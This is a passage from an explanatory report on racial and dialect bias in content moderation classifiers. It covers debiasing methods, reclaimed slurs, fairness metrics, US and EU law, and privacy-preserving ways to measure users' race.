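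In the earlier invented example, annotators labelled 23.5% of AAE posts and 12.7% of other posts offensive, so β is 0.108. If offensive posts score 4 units of log-odds higher than acceptable ones, erasure lowers the scores of AAE posts by 0.43 relative to other posts with the same label. If the labels were correct, the classifier would miss more abuse written in AAE. But in that example 10% of posts in each group were truly offensive, so the difference in labels came from the annotators' bias, and the lower scores would offset some of that bias.

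He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes the attribute separately among posts with each label. This version avoids the forced difference in scores but treats the labels as correct, so it would preserve the annotators' bias in this example. The original version therefore suits cases where the groups truly break the rules equally often, and the new one suits cases where the labels are accurate and the rates differ. He and colleagues tested both on images, including faces and chest X-rays, rather than text, so the benefit for moderation is still hypothetical.

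### Steering a language model

Developers can use activation steering to delete or add a concept by changing a language model's internal states as it processes a post. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept this way is a special case of LEACE when the internal states have been standardised, so it shares LEACE's weakness against non-linear models.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used the adding kind when it added its dialect direction back in at four layers. The state h in each of these layers becomes

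h′ = h + βwv

where v is the dialect direction, w is the layer's weight and β here sets the strength. In a test of six open models, this raised how often a model gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same sentiment label. Phi-4 improved most clearly among the more consistent models, from 74% to 86%, while Llama 3.1 improved from 51% to only 65%.

The side effects were mostly small. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points, and prediction error on SAE text rose by less than 5% for five models, but by 19% for Phi-3. Greater agreement between the labels for two versions of a tweet doesn't prove greater accuracy, because both labels can be wrong. The experiment also didn't test moderation.

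### Rewriting the post

A system can also rewrite the text before anyone judges it. Unlike changes to a classifier's representation, this could also reduce bias in human moderators. In *Style Pooling*, Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) built a model that rewrites text either to keep only the features that groups share or to mix in features from all of them. Keeping only shared features improved fairness more in their main test, which concerned writers' ages.

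The first approach could easily end up translating everyone's writing into the majority's style. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick call this risk "white-washing". In a test that used invented misspellings as markers of style, their model replaced them with the most common spelling 99.2% of the time. The model also damaged meaning in the age test, where it cut "these were common phrases" to "these were common".

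Even a fluent translation of AAE can lose meaning, such as the habitual sense of "be" when "he be working" becomes "he is working". A platform that moderates only the translation might also leave up a racist attack if the translator softened a slur.

It matters whether the platform publishes the rewritten text or only gives a copy to the classifier. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found a language model's corrections of AAE hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used the dialect. That is a good reason to let authors, not the platform, control any change to what others read. *StyleRemix* (2024), a tool for hiding an author's identity, lets users choose which features of their style to change. If the platform uses a translation only for scoring, it can leave the published post unchanged, but it should show human reviewers the original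 in case the translation is wrong.

### Different thresholds for different dialects

The last place to intervene is the decision itself. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes methods that choose a separate threshold for each group to balance true and false positives. These methods don't require retraining the classifier, so they also work for a model bought from another company, provided it returns scores. Ghimire considers a seemingly neutral threshold more harmful than the biased score it acts on, because the threshold turns the score into a penalty.

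In the earlier bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.8 wrongly flagged 767 of every 100,000 harmless AAE posts and 173 of every 100,000 harmless SAE posts. Raising the threshold to 0.89 for AAE alone would reduce the AAE figure to 173 as well. How many more abusive AAE posts this would miss depends on how the classifier scores them. If it scores them too high by the same amount as harmless AAE posts, the new threshold corrects the error for both.

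But suppose a slur or threat dominates the score of an abusive post, so that dialect makes no difference. If the log-odds of abusive posts in both dialects are centred on 2, with the same spread as before, the classifier misses 34% of them at a threshold of 0.8 and 54% at 0.89. The platform would equalise the false positive rates but miss more of the abuse written in AAE, some of which targets Black women and other Black users.

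*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) also proves that thresholds can't always equalise, across groups, both the share of flagged posts that break the rules and the share of unflagged posts that are acceptable. Using a separate threshold for each dialect would require the platform to estimate the dialect of every post, and a troll could imitate AAE to get the more lenient threshold. It also remains open whether separate thresholds would be fair or lawful.

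### Matching the remedy to the cause

A developer can narrow down the cause by having fluent AAE speakers check a sample of the labels and by comparing how the dataset's creators collected posts in each dialect. The table lists a suggested starting point for each cause. These suggestions are partly inferences from how the methods work, because researchers have not compared them all on one dataset.

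| Cause | Remedy to try first | Remedy likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators misread harmless AAE | Correct the labels | Reweighting, which keeps the wrong labels |
| A keyword search collected too many offensive AAE posts | Reweight, or add randomly chosen posts | Relabelling, since the labels are already correct |
| The data contain too little harmless AAE | Add well-labelled AAE posts | Filtering, which may leave even less |
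| Accurate labels show different rates of violation | Remove dialect separately within each label | Erasure across the whole dataset, which distorts scores |
| A purchased model is biased and can't be retrained | Separate thresholds, or a translation for scoring | Any method that needs the training data |

Sampling and annotation can both be biased, as Garg and colleagues note, so a dataset may need more than one remedy. Developers also need to test the result on recent posts from their own platform, because little of the improvement from filtering carried over to authors with self-reported race.

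That test has to include missed abuse. Sabadin and colleagues studied eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if researchers report only false positives. The same could happen with dialects. A classifier that never flagged AAE text would have a false positive rate of zero for that dialect but would miss every threat written in it.

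## Should a moderation system take the author's race into account?

A platform should check whether its mistakes affect people of one race more than others, but it should not guess an author's race to decide whether to remove a post. The guesses are too unreliable, and the way someone uses a word can reveal more than the author's race does. Strictly race-blind moderation, whose rules and inputs ignore the race of both the author and the target, also has serious faults, and reclaimed slurs are the hardest case for it.

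### The case for race-blind moderation

The simplest argument against considering the author's race is that the same words should have the same consequences for everyone. In 2017 Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, told ProPublica, a US news organisation, that the company wanted consistent standards worldwide even if they did not always produce perfect outcomes. Facebook (2020) told US senators that it tries to enforce its policies consistently.

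In 2021, YouTube added a statement to its rules that it applies them to everyone equally, whatever the creator's background. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint* (2023) treats this as an enforceable promise not to moderate people differently because of their identity. A platform that makes such a promise and then gives Black authors a more lenient rule may be breaking its contract with other users.

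A system that considers race also needs a way to learn each author's race. If the platform asks, some users will refuse or lie, and if it infers race from their posts, it is profiling them. The platform would also have to decide who counts as Black, and whether that includes people of mixed heritage and recent immigrants who may not share African American norms about a word. If the system treated posts in AAE more leniently, people who wanted to evade the rules would have a reason to imitate the dialect.

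### What happened when Facebook ignored race

A race-blind classifier can still penalise AAE. Race-blind rules can also fail the people whom abuse targets, as Facebook's history shows.

ProPublica obtained slides that Facebook used to train its reviewers, which showed that the company's hate speech rules protected white men but not female drivers or Black children. The rules protected groups defined entirely by characteristics such as race and sex, and adding an unprotected characteristic, such as age or driving, removed most of the protection. Reviewers therefore deleted a post by the Black activist Didi Delgado that called all white people racist, but left up a congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims.

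Danielle Citron, a law professor, blamed this on "color-blindness", which she said protected the people who needed it least. But the treatment of subgroups was at least as much to blame, since a race-blind rule that protected subgroups would have covered black children too. *Hateful Conduct*, the current policy of Facebook's parent company, Meta, treats age as a protected characteristic when it is mentioned along with another one, such as race.

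People who describe discrimination often criticise white people, and Facebook's systems often removed such posts automatically, according to Nieman Lab (2020). In 2020 Facebook set its automated systems to treat comments about "whites", "men" and "Americans" as "low sensitivity". Fox Business' *Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech* says the change would reduce deletions by about 10,000 a day. Facebook still classed contemptuous comments about these groups as hate speech, and users could still report them.

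Both accounts rely on the Washington Post's reporting on internal documents, and neither establishes how many of the 10,000 deletions were mistakes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Facebook Discriminating Against Whites, Males, Americans in Its "Hate Speech" Policy* states its objection in its title. The objection has some merit because the change gave similar insults different priority depending on their target. Ranking posts by the severity of the abuse would be easier to defend. If the worst abuse falls mostly on Black people, such a ranking would protect them more without a separate rule for each race.

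Facebook's researchers tried something close to this in 2019, when they asked thousands of users to rank abusive posts and then recommended ways to curb the worst of them. According to Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021), officials declined to adopt the recommendations because they feared the new system would favour some vulnerable groups over others and provoke a backlash from "conservative partners".

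Meta then loosened its rules in January 2025. Schneider (2025) recorded in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that the new version dropped the statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion. Meta's tracked changes show that the detailed list of banned expressions no longer includes "I hate" or "I don't respect", although the introduction still bans contempt for protected groups. The rules still take some account of the target's race, since they name particular stereotypes because of their history, such as comparisons of Black people to apes or farm equipment.

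### Reclaimed slurs and the speaker's identity

The 2020 change concerned the race of targets, but reclaimed slurs raise the question of the author's race, because the same sentence can express solidarity from one person and contempt from another. Meta bans slurs but allows people to use them "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if their intention is clear. This exception applies to every group on the same terms, but it is not race-blind, because whether a racial slur refers to the speaker depends on the speaker's race.

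In a rap battle on Instagram, a Black rapper repeatedly used the n-word, and a white rapper then repeated the sequence, replacing the n-word with a derogatory word for white people. Meta removed the video, then restored it after an appeal to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its decisions. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes both uses as self-referential. If each rapper had performed the other's lines, the same rule could have led to the opposite decision.

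To state this formally, let x be the text of a post, A the author's group, and Y = 1 if the post breaks the rules. For most posts, the author's group makes no difference once the text is known:

P(Y = 1 | x, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | x) for every group a

A death threat breaks the rules whoever writes it, and "She at the library studying" breaks none. For some posts with reclaimed slurs, however,

P(Y = 1 | x, A = in-group) < P(Y = 1 | x, A = out-group)

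Most debiasing methods assume that the first equation always holds. Garg and colleagues, for example, treat any variation in toxicity predictions with the speaker's racial background as unintended bias. That is the right standard for grammar, but for a reclaimed slur it can require a classifier to give one answer where there are two. A classifier that receives only the text can do no better than the average:

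P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ_a P(Y = 1 | x, A = a) P(A = a | x)

Suppose 1,000 posts each consist of the same short sentence containing the n-word. Black authors wrote 600 of them, of which 5% are attacks, and other people wrote 400, of which 60% are attacks. That makes 30 + 240 = 270 attacks, or 27% of the posts. The platform misses all 270 attacks if it leaves every post up, and wrongly removes 730 posts if it takes them all down.

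A platform that knew every author's race could leave up the posts by Black authors and remove the rest. It would then miss 30 attacks and wrongly remove 160 acceptable posts, making 190 mistakes instead of 270. But everyone else who used the word acceptably, perhaps to quote a lyric, would lose their post because of their race.

Some people will also object to a slur whoever uses it. The Oversight Board noted a concern that a reclaimed word may still sound like a slur to some audiences, whatever the speaker intended. A platform can let those readers hide the word without removing the post for everyone.

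The same conflict has reached the US Supreme Court. As AEI's *Reclaimed Words and a Meta Oversight Board Decision Reveal Problems* (2025) recounts, the US trademark office refused to register the name of a band called The Slants because the word disparages Asians. The band's members were Asian and had chosen the name to reclaim it. They won in 2017 because the Court held that the First Amendment doesn't allow the government to refuse trademarks for being offensive. The ruling did not create an exception for members of the group, and private platforms can still ban the word.

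### Wrong guesses and imitation

The gain in the example disappears quickly if the platform has to guess. Let e be the share of authors in each group whose race it gets wrong. The number of mistakes is then

190 + 620e

The platform makes fewer mistakes than it would by leaving everything up only if its error rate e is below 80 / 620, or about 13%. At an error rate of 20%, it makes 314 mistakes. Most of the additional mistakes are removals of acceptable posts by Black authors whom the platform takes for outsiders.

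Real guesses from single posts could be much less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised only 17% of Black authors in the test described earlier. At that rate, the platform would remove 498 of the 600 posts by Black authors, 473 of them wrongly. A post with a reclaimed slur might offer better clues than an average post, but wrongful removals would still mainly affect Black people who write in SAE or whose posts are too short to contain any sign of dialect.

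Someone who imitates African American English (AAE) to mock Black people could receive leniency meant for Black authors. This can happen if the platform requires a higher score to act on posts in AAE or excuses slurs in them. Correcting a penalty against AAE doesn't create this advantage, because an imitator gains nothing if the classifier gives equivalent posts the same score whether or not they are in AAE.

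A platform can further limit the incentive by keeping threats and targeted abuse outside any exception for reclaimed slurs. An imitator might then get away with using a slur in an ambiguous joke, but not with using one to attack somebody. Trying to detect "fake" AAE automatically would be a mistake, because some people who aren't Black speak AAE sincerely, and a model that classifies authenticity could also reject Black writers who don't match the patterns it associates with the dialect.

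### Can context do the work?

Platforms often have better evidence than race. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 posts, 90% of the attacks and 10% of the acceptable uses were replies to strangers. A platform that removed only the replies to strangers would miss 27 attacks and wrongly remove 73 acceptable posts. That is 100 mistakes, compared with the 190 it would make if it knew everyone's race and nothing else. The figures are invented, but they show that race is useful here only as a rough clue to the relationship between the people involved.

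Reviewers have often lacked this evidence. Allan (2017), writing for Facebook in *Hard Questions*, said the company judged a reported post by its text or images alone, without the context of the author's friendships. Facebook had removed a post in which the Black activist Shaun King shared racist hate mail to condemn it, and later restored the post and apologised. Reviewers could have avoided this mistake without knowing King's race if they had known he was quoting someone else.

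More context doesn't always require more personal data. In the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, Meta removed part of a political poem spread across several images because moderators assessed only the image that contained slurs. The Board recommended showing them the whole post. But context helps only if moderators use it. In the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), the user had stated that the aim was to take back the power of hurtful terms, and Meta still removed the post.

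Meta's default makes such mistakes more likely. The company leans towards treating a listed slur as a violation when context is missing, according to its *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, last updated in 2022. People who use the word among friends rarely explain themselves, so this default fits outsiders' expectations better than the community's own.

Appeals can correct some of these errors without any record of the author's race. In the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), which includes the rap battle, all five users explained why they had used the words, and Meta restored their posts only after the Board raised the cases. Meta now lets users add context to an appeal, but the Board didn't know in which countries and languages this option was available. Meta was still considering whether to prioritize appeals that claim a policy exception.

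Appeals don't remove the disparity. If a platform wrongly removes 80 posts by Black authors and 40 by white authors, and appeals restore half of each group's posts, 40 and 20 posts stay down. The ratio is still two to one, and the authors whose posts were restored have lost time and readers.

Community-run moderation leaves decisions to people who know the community's norms. Blacksky, a social media community built by and for Black users, has members vote on the labels its moderators use. Lauwerends (2026) explains in *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* that these include labels for anti-Black harassment and for "Digital Blackface", the use of Black identities or imagery by people who aren't Black.

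The second label shows that community moderation sometimes depends on knowledge of race, because moderators have to judge whether the author is Black. They probably know more about the account than a classifier would, but they can still wrongly accuse someone. Blacksky's approach also can't help Black users whose posts disappear from Instagram. Its main lesson for larger platforms is that people who use a reclaimed word should help write the rules about it.

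Language models might make context easier to use, since they can read a whole conversation. In March 2026, Meta announced plans to use advanced AI models for moderation, and the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites evidence on how such models can analyse context without introducing bias. Until there is good evidence that they can, a reasonable policy is to send ambiguous slurs to human reviewers. EFF, a US digital rights group, similarly recommends automated removal only when a company is confident enough in its accuracy.

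### Which kind of equality matters for removals?

Even a platform that never uses race in its decisions has to choose which measure to compare across racial groups when it checks those decisions for bias. It could compare flag rates, error rates or precision, which is the share of flagged posts that break the rules. If the groups break the rules at different rates, a classifier can't make all three measures equal across them.

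Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derives the relationship between them. If p is the share of a group's posts that break the rules, then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless precision is 100% or the classifier catches nothing.

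The two invented groups below have 1,000 posts each. In group A, 200 posts break the rules, and in group B, 100 do. The last three columns show group B's results if the platform catches 80% of violations in both groups and makes one measure for group B equal to group A's.

| | Group A | B: same error rates | B: same precision | B: same flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged | 160 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
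| Acceptable posts flagged | 40 | 45 | 20 | 120 |
| Flag rate | 20% | 12.5% | 10% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 2.2% | 13.3% |
| Precision | 80% | 64% | 80% | 40% |

Better engineering can reduce these conflicts but can't make all three measures equal, because even a perfect classifier would flag the two groups at different rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation in both groups. Then the groups can have the same average score for violating posts and the same average score for acceptable posts only if their base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

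For removals, the false positive rate by author matters most because it is the risk that someone who follows the rules will lose a post. Under equal precision, that risk would be more than twice as high for group A, only because other members of the group broke the rules more often. Equal flag rates are even worse, since the platform would have to flag 75 more acceptable posts by group B than under equal error rates. Precision is more useful for deciding whether a flag is reliable enough to act on without a human reviewer.

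Comparing false positive rates between groups has weaknesses. Biased labels distort the rates, as earlier sections showed. One group may also write more acceptable posts that are hard to classify, perhaps because its members often discuss racism, so even a system with accurate scores would wrongly flag that group more often. A gap in the rates is therefore a reason to investigate. A platform should close it by lowering the higher rate, not by wrongly flagging more posts from the other group. The platform also needs to check how much of the abuse aimed at each group it misses.

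### What the law requires

US law makes it hard to challenge an unintended disparity in moderation. Disparate-impact law lets people challenge a neutral practice that harms one group disproportionately, without proving intent, but the main federal statutes cover areas such as employment and housing. None clearly covers the removal of ordinary social media posts. In April 2025, the president also ordered federal agencies to give lower priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

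In *Newman v. Google*, Black and Hispanic video makers claimed that YouTube's algorithm restricted their videos but not similar ones by white users. Their constitutional claims failed because YouTube is not part of the government. They also sued under Section 1981, a civil rights law that bars racial discrimination in contracts. That law requires proof of intent, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) found too few facts to make intentional discrimination plausible.

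The remaining issue was YouTube's promise of equal treatment. In 2023, the court accepted that an algorithm could discriminate by race but found that the plaintiffs had not shown that YouTube's did. They had compared 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones, 26 of which came from large corporations that they counted as white. In one case, they compared a makeup tutorial that joked about the Ku Klux Klan with tutorials that didn't. The plaintiffs had already had several chances to improve their complaint, and the court dismissed it permanently. A better comparison would have strengthened their case, but outsiders can rarely see enough of a platform's decisions to measure its error rates.

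*How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'* (Thakur, 2026) argues that focusing on intent hides discrimination that is visible in outcomes. It compares platforms' policies with *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 Supreme Court decision that made it much harder to challenge voting maps for weakening minority voters' influence. The decision doesn't govern platforms, but it moves in the same direction as the executive order.

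Race-aware moderation could be legally riskier than a biased race-blind system, because Section 1981 protects people of every race from intentional discrimination. A platform that deliberately removed a white user's post and left up an identical one by a Black user might have to defend that choice in court. It could argue that the First Amendment protects its editorial decisions, or rely on Section 230, which shields platforms from many claims over users' posts. An exception based on how someone uses a slur would probably be safer than one based on the author's inferred race.

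The EU places more of the burden on platforms. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that their services pose to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. They must consider how their moderation systems contribute to those risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A platform that knew its classifier over-flagged a minority's dialect would find it hard to justify ignoring the problem, even if it was unintentional. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to meet these duties.

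The Act does not define an acceptable gap in error rates or require platforms to record users' race, which data protection law restricts. Evidence about AAE can't replace tests of the languages and dialects that minorities in Europe use. But the Act gives approved researchers a way to request platform data on these risks, which the plaintiffs in *Newman* lacked. It also entitles users to reasons for a removal and bars larger services from leaving complaint decisions entirely to automated systems.

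## How can bias be measured without exposing users' race?

A platform can test whether a classifier reacts to dialect without collecting data about its users, but it can't compare wrongful removals by race without some measure of their race. Any such measure creates sensitive data that someone could leak, an authority could demand or the platform could use for targeting. The best compromise is probably to run matched tests for dialect first, then ask volunteers for their race using a method that hides individual answers from the platform.

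A poor measure is also easy to dismiss. When Facebook researchers tested proposed Instagram rules in 2019, they inferred users' race from their activity, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*. The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users* reports that the company called the method flawed. The objection may have been fair, because the activity that led researchers to classify someone as Black could also have triggered the rules.

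### How measuring race can harm users

Inferring race can harm people even if nobody keeps the result. Someone who writes "She at the library studying" may not want to tell the platform their race. Bogen (2024), in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, warns that such guesses are risky both when inaccurate and when too accurate. A wrong guess misrepresents the person, and a right one may reveal something they had kept private.

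Storing a guess about a user's race creates a separate risk. If a platform saves the guess next to an account name, it could later be exposed in a data breach or used for advertising. Deleting it after the test prevents this. Even a wrong guess can harm the user, because whoever obtains it may treat it as true.

A platform that stores no race labels may still hold information about users' race in the representations that models compute from their posts. Platforms can save these representations, for example to recommend similar posts, and earlier experiments recovered dialect and estimated race from such data. Someone who obtained the representations and knew the race of a few thousand authors could train a classifier to predict race from them and apply it to everyone else. To prevent this, the platform would have to delete the representations or restrict access to them, whether or not it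 measures bias.

### Ways to measure

| Method | Main weakness | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | Few people answer, and they may differ from the rest | Users choose to share, but their answers are sensitive |
| Surname and location | Errors vary with age and neighbourhood | Guesses race without asking, from names and addresses |
| Profile photos | Appearance is a poor guide to identity | Requires analysis of faces, often by another company |
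| Dialect estimator | Misses Black authors who write in SAE | Draws a racial inference from ordinary posts |
| Matched AAE and SAE texts | Can't show how many users lost posts | Almost none |

Asking people is the best way to learn how they identify, but most don't answer. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had stated their race in its voluntary survey. That is still a huge number of people, so who is in the sample is a bigger problem than its size.

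Suppose a platform wrongly removes posts by 10% of its Black users and 10% of its white users. If Black users who have lost a post are twice as likely as other Black users to answer a survey about fairness, the estimated rate for Black users will be 18% (0.2 / 1.1). If losing a post doesn't affect whether white users answer, the survey will show a false gap of 8 points. The survey could also understate the rate for Black users because, as Bogen notes, groups harmed by earlier data collection may be less willing to answer.

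Companies often fill the gaps with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with census figures for their area:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ_r′ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to racial group r, and P(g | r) is the share of that group who live in area g. Suppose 40% of people with a particular surname are Black and 60% are white, and that an area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%.

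The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group. Badrinarayanan and colleagues concede that this is probably untrue. For example, Asian Americans named Kim may be more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere. They also cite evidence that BISG works less well for younger people, which is a serious drawback for social media. A platform can't use BISG if its users go by nicknames and give no location.

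Researchers can also compare places without estimating anyone's race. Bogen reports that researchers at Twitter used the racial make-up of counties to study its timeline, and were careful to describe their results as differences between counties. But unfair treatment of Black users in mostly white counties could have little effect on such a comparison.

The face-analysis service that Huang and colleagues used to label users' race from photos agreed with crowdworkers on 88.4% of 250 users across five languages, but this average makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Agreement was 96% for Italian, where the service had classed about 98% of users as white, so always answering "white" would have done about as well. For Portuguese, where the white and non-white groups were almost equal, agreement was 78%. Bogen also cites health research in which observers' records of race had error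 rates of up to 66% compared with people's own answers.

Huang and colleagues planned to publish the inferred labels but withhold user IDs and photos. This may not protect people if a dataset includes the exact text of public tweets, because someone could search for a sentence and find its author.

A dialect estimator is easy to use because it needs only the posts, but it makes an inference that the people who wrote them may not expect. Calling the result a "dialect score" offers them little protection if somebody later treats it as their race. The estimator also has the circularity described earlier.

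Matched AAE and SAE texts avoid nearly all of this because researchers or paid volunteers can write them. If the texts reveal a dialect penalty, the platform can start to fix it without knowing anyone's race. The pairs don't reveal penalties for topic, however. They may also be unlike real posts, so fluent AAE speakers need to check them.

### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Suppose that 1,000 Black authors and 1,000 white authors each write one acceptable post. A classifier wrongly flags 15% of the posts by Black authors and 5% of those by white authors, so the true gap is 10 points. An estimator mislabels 20% of the authors in each group, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's. The measured rates are then

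Labelled Black: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%

Labelled white: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

If an estimator of users' race mislabels a share e of each of two equal-sized groups, the measured gap between them is 1 − 2e times the true one. A 20% error rate, for example, shrinks a 10-point gap to 6 points. An analyst who knew e could divide the measured gap by 1 − 2e to estimate the true one, but this would also magnify random noise. At a 20% error rate, the audit would need roughly 2.8 times as many people to be as precise as one with correct labels.

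The distortion is worse when one group is small. If Black authors wrote only 100 of 1,000 acceptable posts, the same error rate would label 80 of their posts and 180 posts by white authors as Black. The measured rates would be 8.1% and 5.3%, a gap of less than 3 points. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows more generally that each group's estimate mixes the true results of several groups. This pulls the estimates towards the majority's result, even when the labels are highly accurate overall.

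An analyst can avoid labelling anyone by using probabilities as weights, as LinkedIn does. For moderation, the false positive rate for group r would be

FPR_r = Σ_i p_ir f_i / Σ_i p_ir

where the sums cover acceptable posts, p_ir is the probability that the author of post i belongs to the group, and f_i is 1 if the classifier flagged the post and 0 if it did not. This protects privacy better but can shrink the gap further. In the example with equal groups, suppose the estimator gives an 80% probability of being Black to everyone it would have labelled Black, and 20% to everyone else. Those probabilities are exactly right, yet the weighted rates are 11.8% and 8.2%, a gap of only 3.6 points. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proves that weighted estimates will often be too small in this way, even when the probabilities are accurate.

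All these calculations assume that the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. The next table keeps the equal groups, the true gap of 10 points and the 20% error rate, and changes only which authors get the wrong label.

| Authors with the wrong label | Rate, labelled Black | Rate, labelled white | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 200 from each group | 13% | 7% | 6 points |
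| 200 Black authors with no flags, and 200 white authors including all 50 with flags | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 200 Black authors including all 150 with flags, and 200 white authors with no flags | 0% | 20% | −20 points |

The last two cases are extreme, but a dialect estimator could push the result towards a 20-point gap because it tends to miss Black authors who write in SAE, whose posts classifiers are less likely to flag. An auditor therefore can't work out from an estimator's accuracy alone how wrong the measured gap is, or even whether it is too large or too small. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes that it is generally impossible to determine a disparity from such indirect information alone.

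Tests on real data have found that estimating people's race can make disparities look larger or smaller than they are. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) used location to estimate the race of US mortgage applicants. Assigning people to a group once their probability of belonging to it passed a threshold generally exaggerated the disparity, and the size of the error depended strongly on the threshold. Bogen, who used to work on fairness at Meta, reports that the company chose a threshold of 50%, partly based on its own validation studies. In a study of car insurance prices, Xin and colleagues compared estimates with the stated race of North Carolina voters and found that errors in the estimates could shrink or enlarge the measured gap. These errors varied with neighbourhoods' racial make-up and economic conditions.

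None of these studies concerned moderation, but the same problem would arise there. A platform that relies on estimates should ask at least a small sample of users their race and check whether the estimator's mistakes are related to the classifier's flags. Meta used a paid panel to validate BISG on its own data.

### Meta's survey

In 2021, Meta announced plans to examine whether its platforms treat people differently by race. MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021) reported that the plans followed years of criticism, including from Black users who said the company had removed their posts about racism as hate speech. Austin (2021) proposed using both BISG and voluntary surveys in *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*.

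Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes a survey that asks US Instagram users for their race. It splits up the information so that no single organisation should be able to link an answer to an account:

1. A user who clicks on the invitation goes to an outside survey firm, YouGov, under a new random number. YouGov sees the answer but not the account. Meta knows which account has which number but doesn't see the answer.
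2. YouGov splits each answer into fragments and distributes them among outside institutions, including Northeastern University, Texas Southern University and the University of Central Florida. It deletes the original within 30 days of doing so.
3. Meta calculates a value for each respondent, such as a classifier's output, then encrypts it and sends it to the institutions under the random number.
4. The institutions calculate a total for each racial group, add random noise and return the encrypted result. Meta can decrypt the total but not the individual answers.

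The fragments reveal nothing separately. Suppose an answer is 1 for "Black" and 0 for anything else, and the system keeps only the last two digits of any sum. YouGov could split a 1 into 37, 81 and 83, which add up to 201 and so count as 01. Someone with two of the fragments couldn't tell whether the answer was 0 or 1, because the missing fragment could be any number from 0 to 99. If each institution adds up its own fragments for all respondents, adding the three sums gives the number of Black respondents without revealing any one answer.

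To measure wrongful flags, Meta would need two totals for each group: the number of acceptable posts and the number of those that the classifier flagged. People would still have to judge which posts were acceptable. The noise could also overwhelm the results for small groups. An error of 10 posts hardly matters if the classifier wrongly flagged 1,000 of a group's posts, but it makes the result almost useless if there were only 15 wrongful flags.

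The design still requires some trust in YouGov, which briefly holds the readable answers. If YouGov gave Meta those answers along with the random numbers, Meta could match them to accounts. Encryption also cannot correct for the people who ignore the invitation.

In its published accounts, Meta doesn't report using this design for moderation. It suggests using the design to check how Instagram ranks posts, whether posts by people of certain races get disproportionate reach, and whether a model works equally well for different groups. A moderation classifier could be one such model, but Meta does not appear to have published a test of one.

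Meta's use of BISG is better documented publicly in advertising than in moderation. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) explains that the company uses BISG, with added noise, to measure an ad's audience by estimated race and reduce disparities in who sees it. Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, verified that Meta met its targets for housing ads between January and April 2023. A legal settlement required that review, which may explain why more evidence is public for ads.

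LinkedIn's design keeps the work inside the company, split between a testing team and the team responsible for the model. The company calculates new BISG estimates for each test and never saves them to disk. It also randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so that nobody can be certain a given record is true, and lets members opt out. These measures address the risks of storing racial data better than those of inferring it, because LinkedIn still estimates the race of people who never stated it. Meta's survey avoids that inference but provides no information about people who don't respond.

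### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data revealing racial or ethnic origin as a special category. It bans companies from processing this data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law.

The ban can also cover inferred race. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that information about someone's partner was special-category data because it could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A platform that uses BISG or a dialect score to estimate race would therefore probably need an exception, no matter how often the estimates are wrong. It is less clear whether an ordinary post is special-category data just because somebody could infer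 the writer's race from its dialect.

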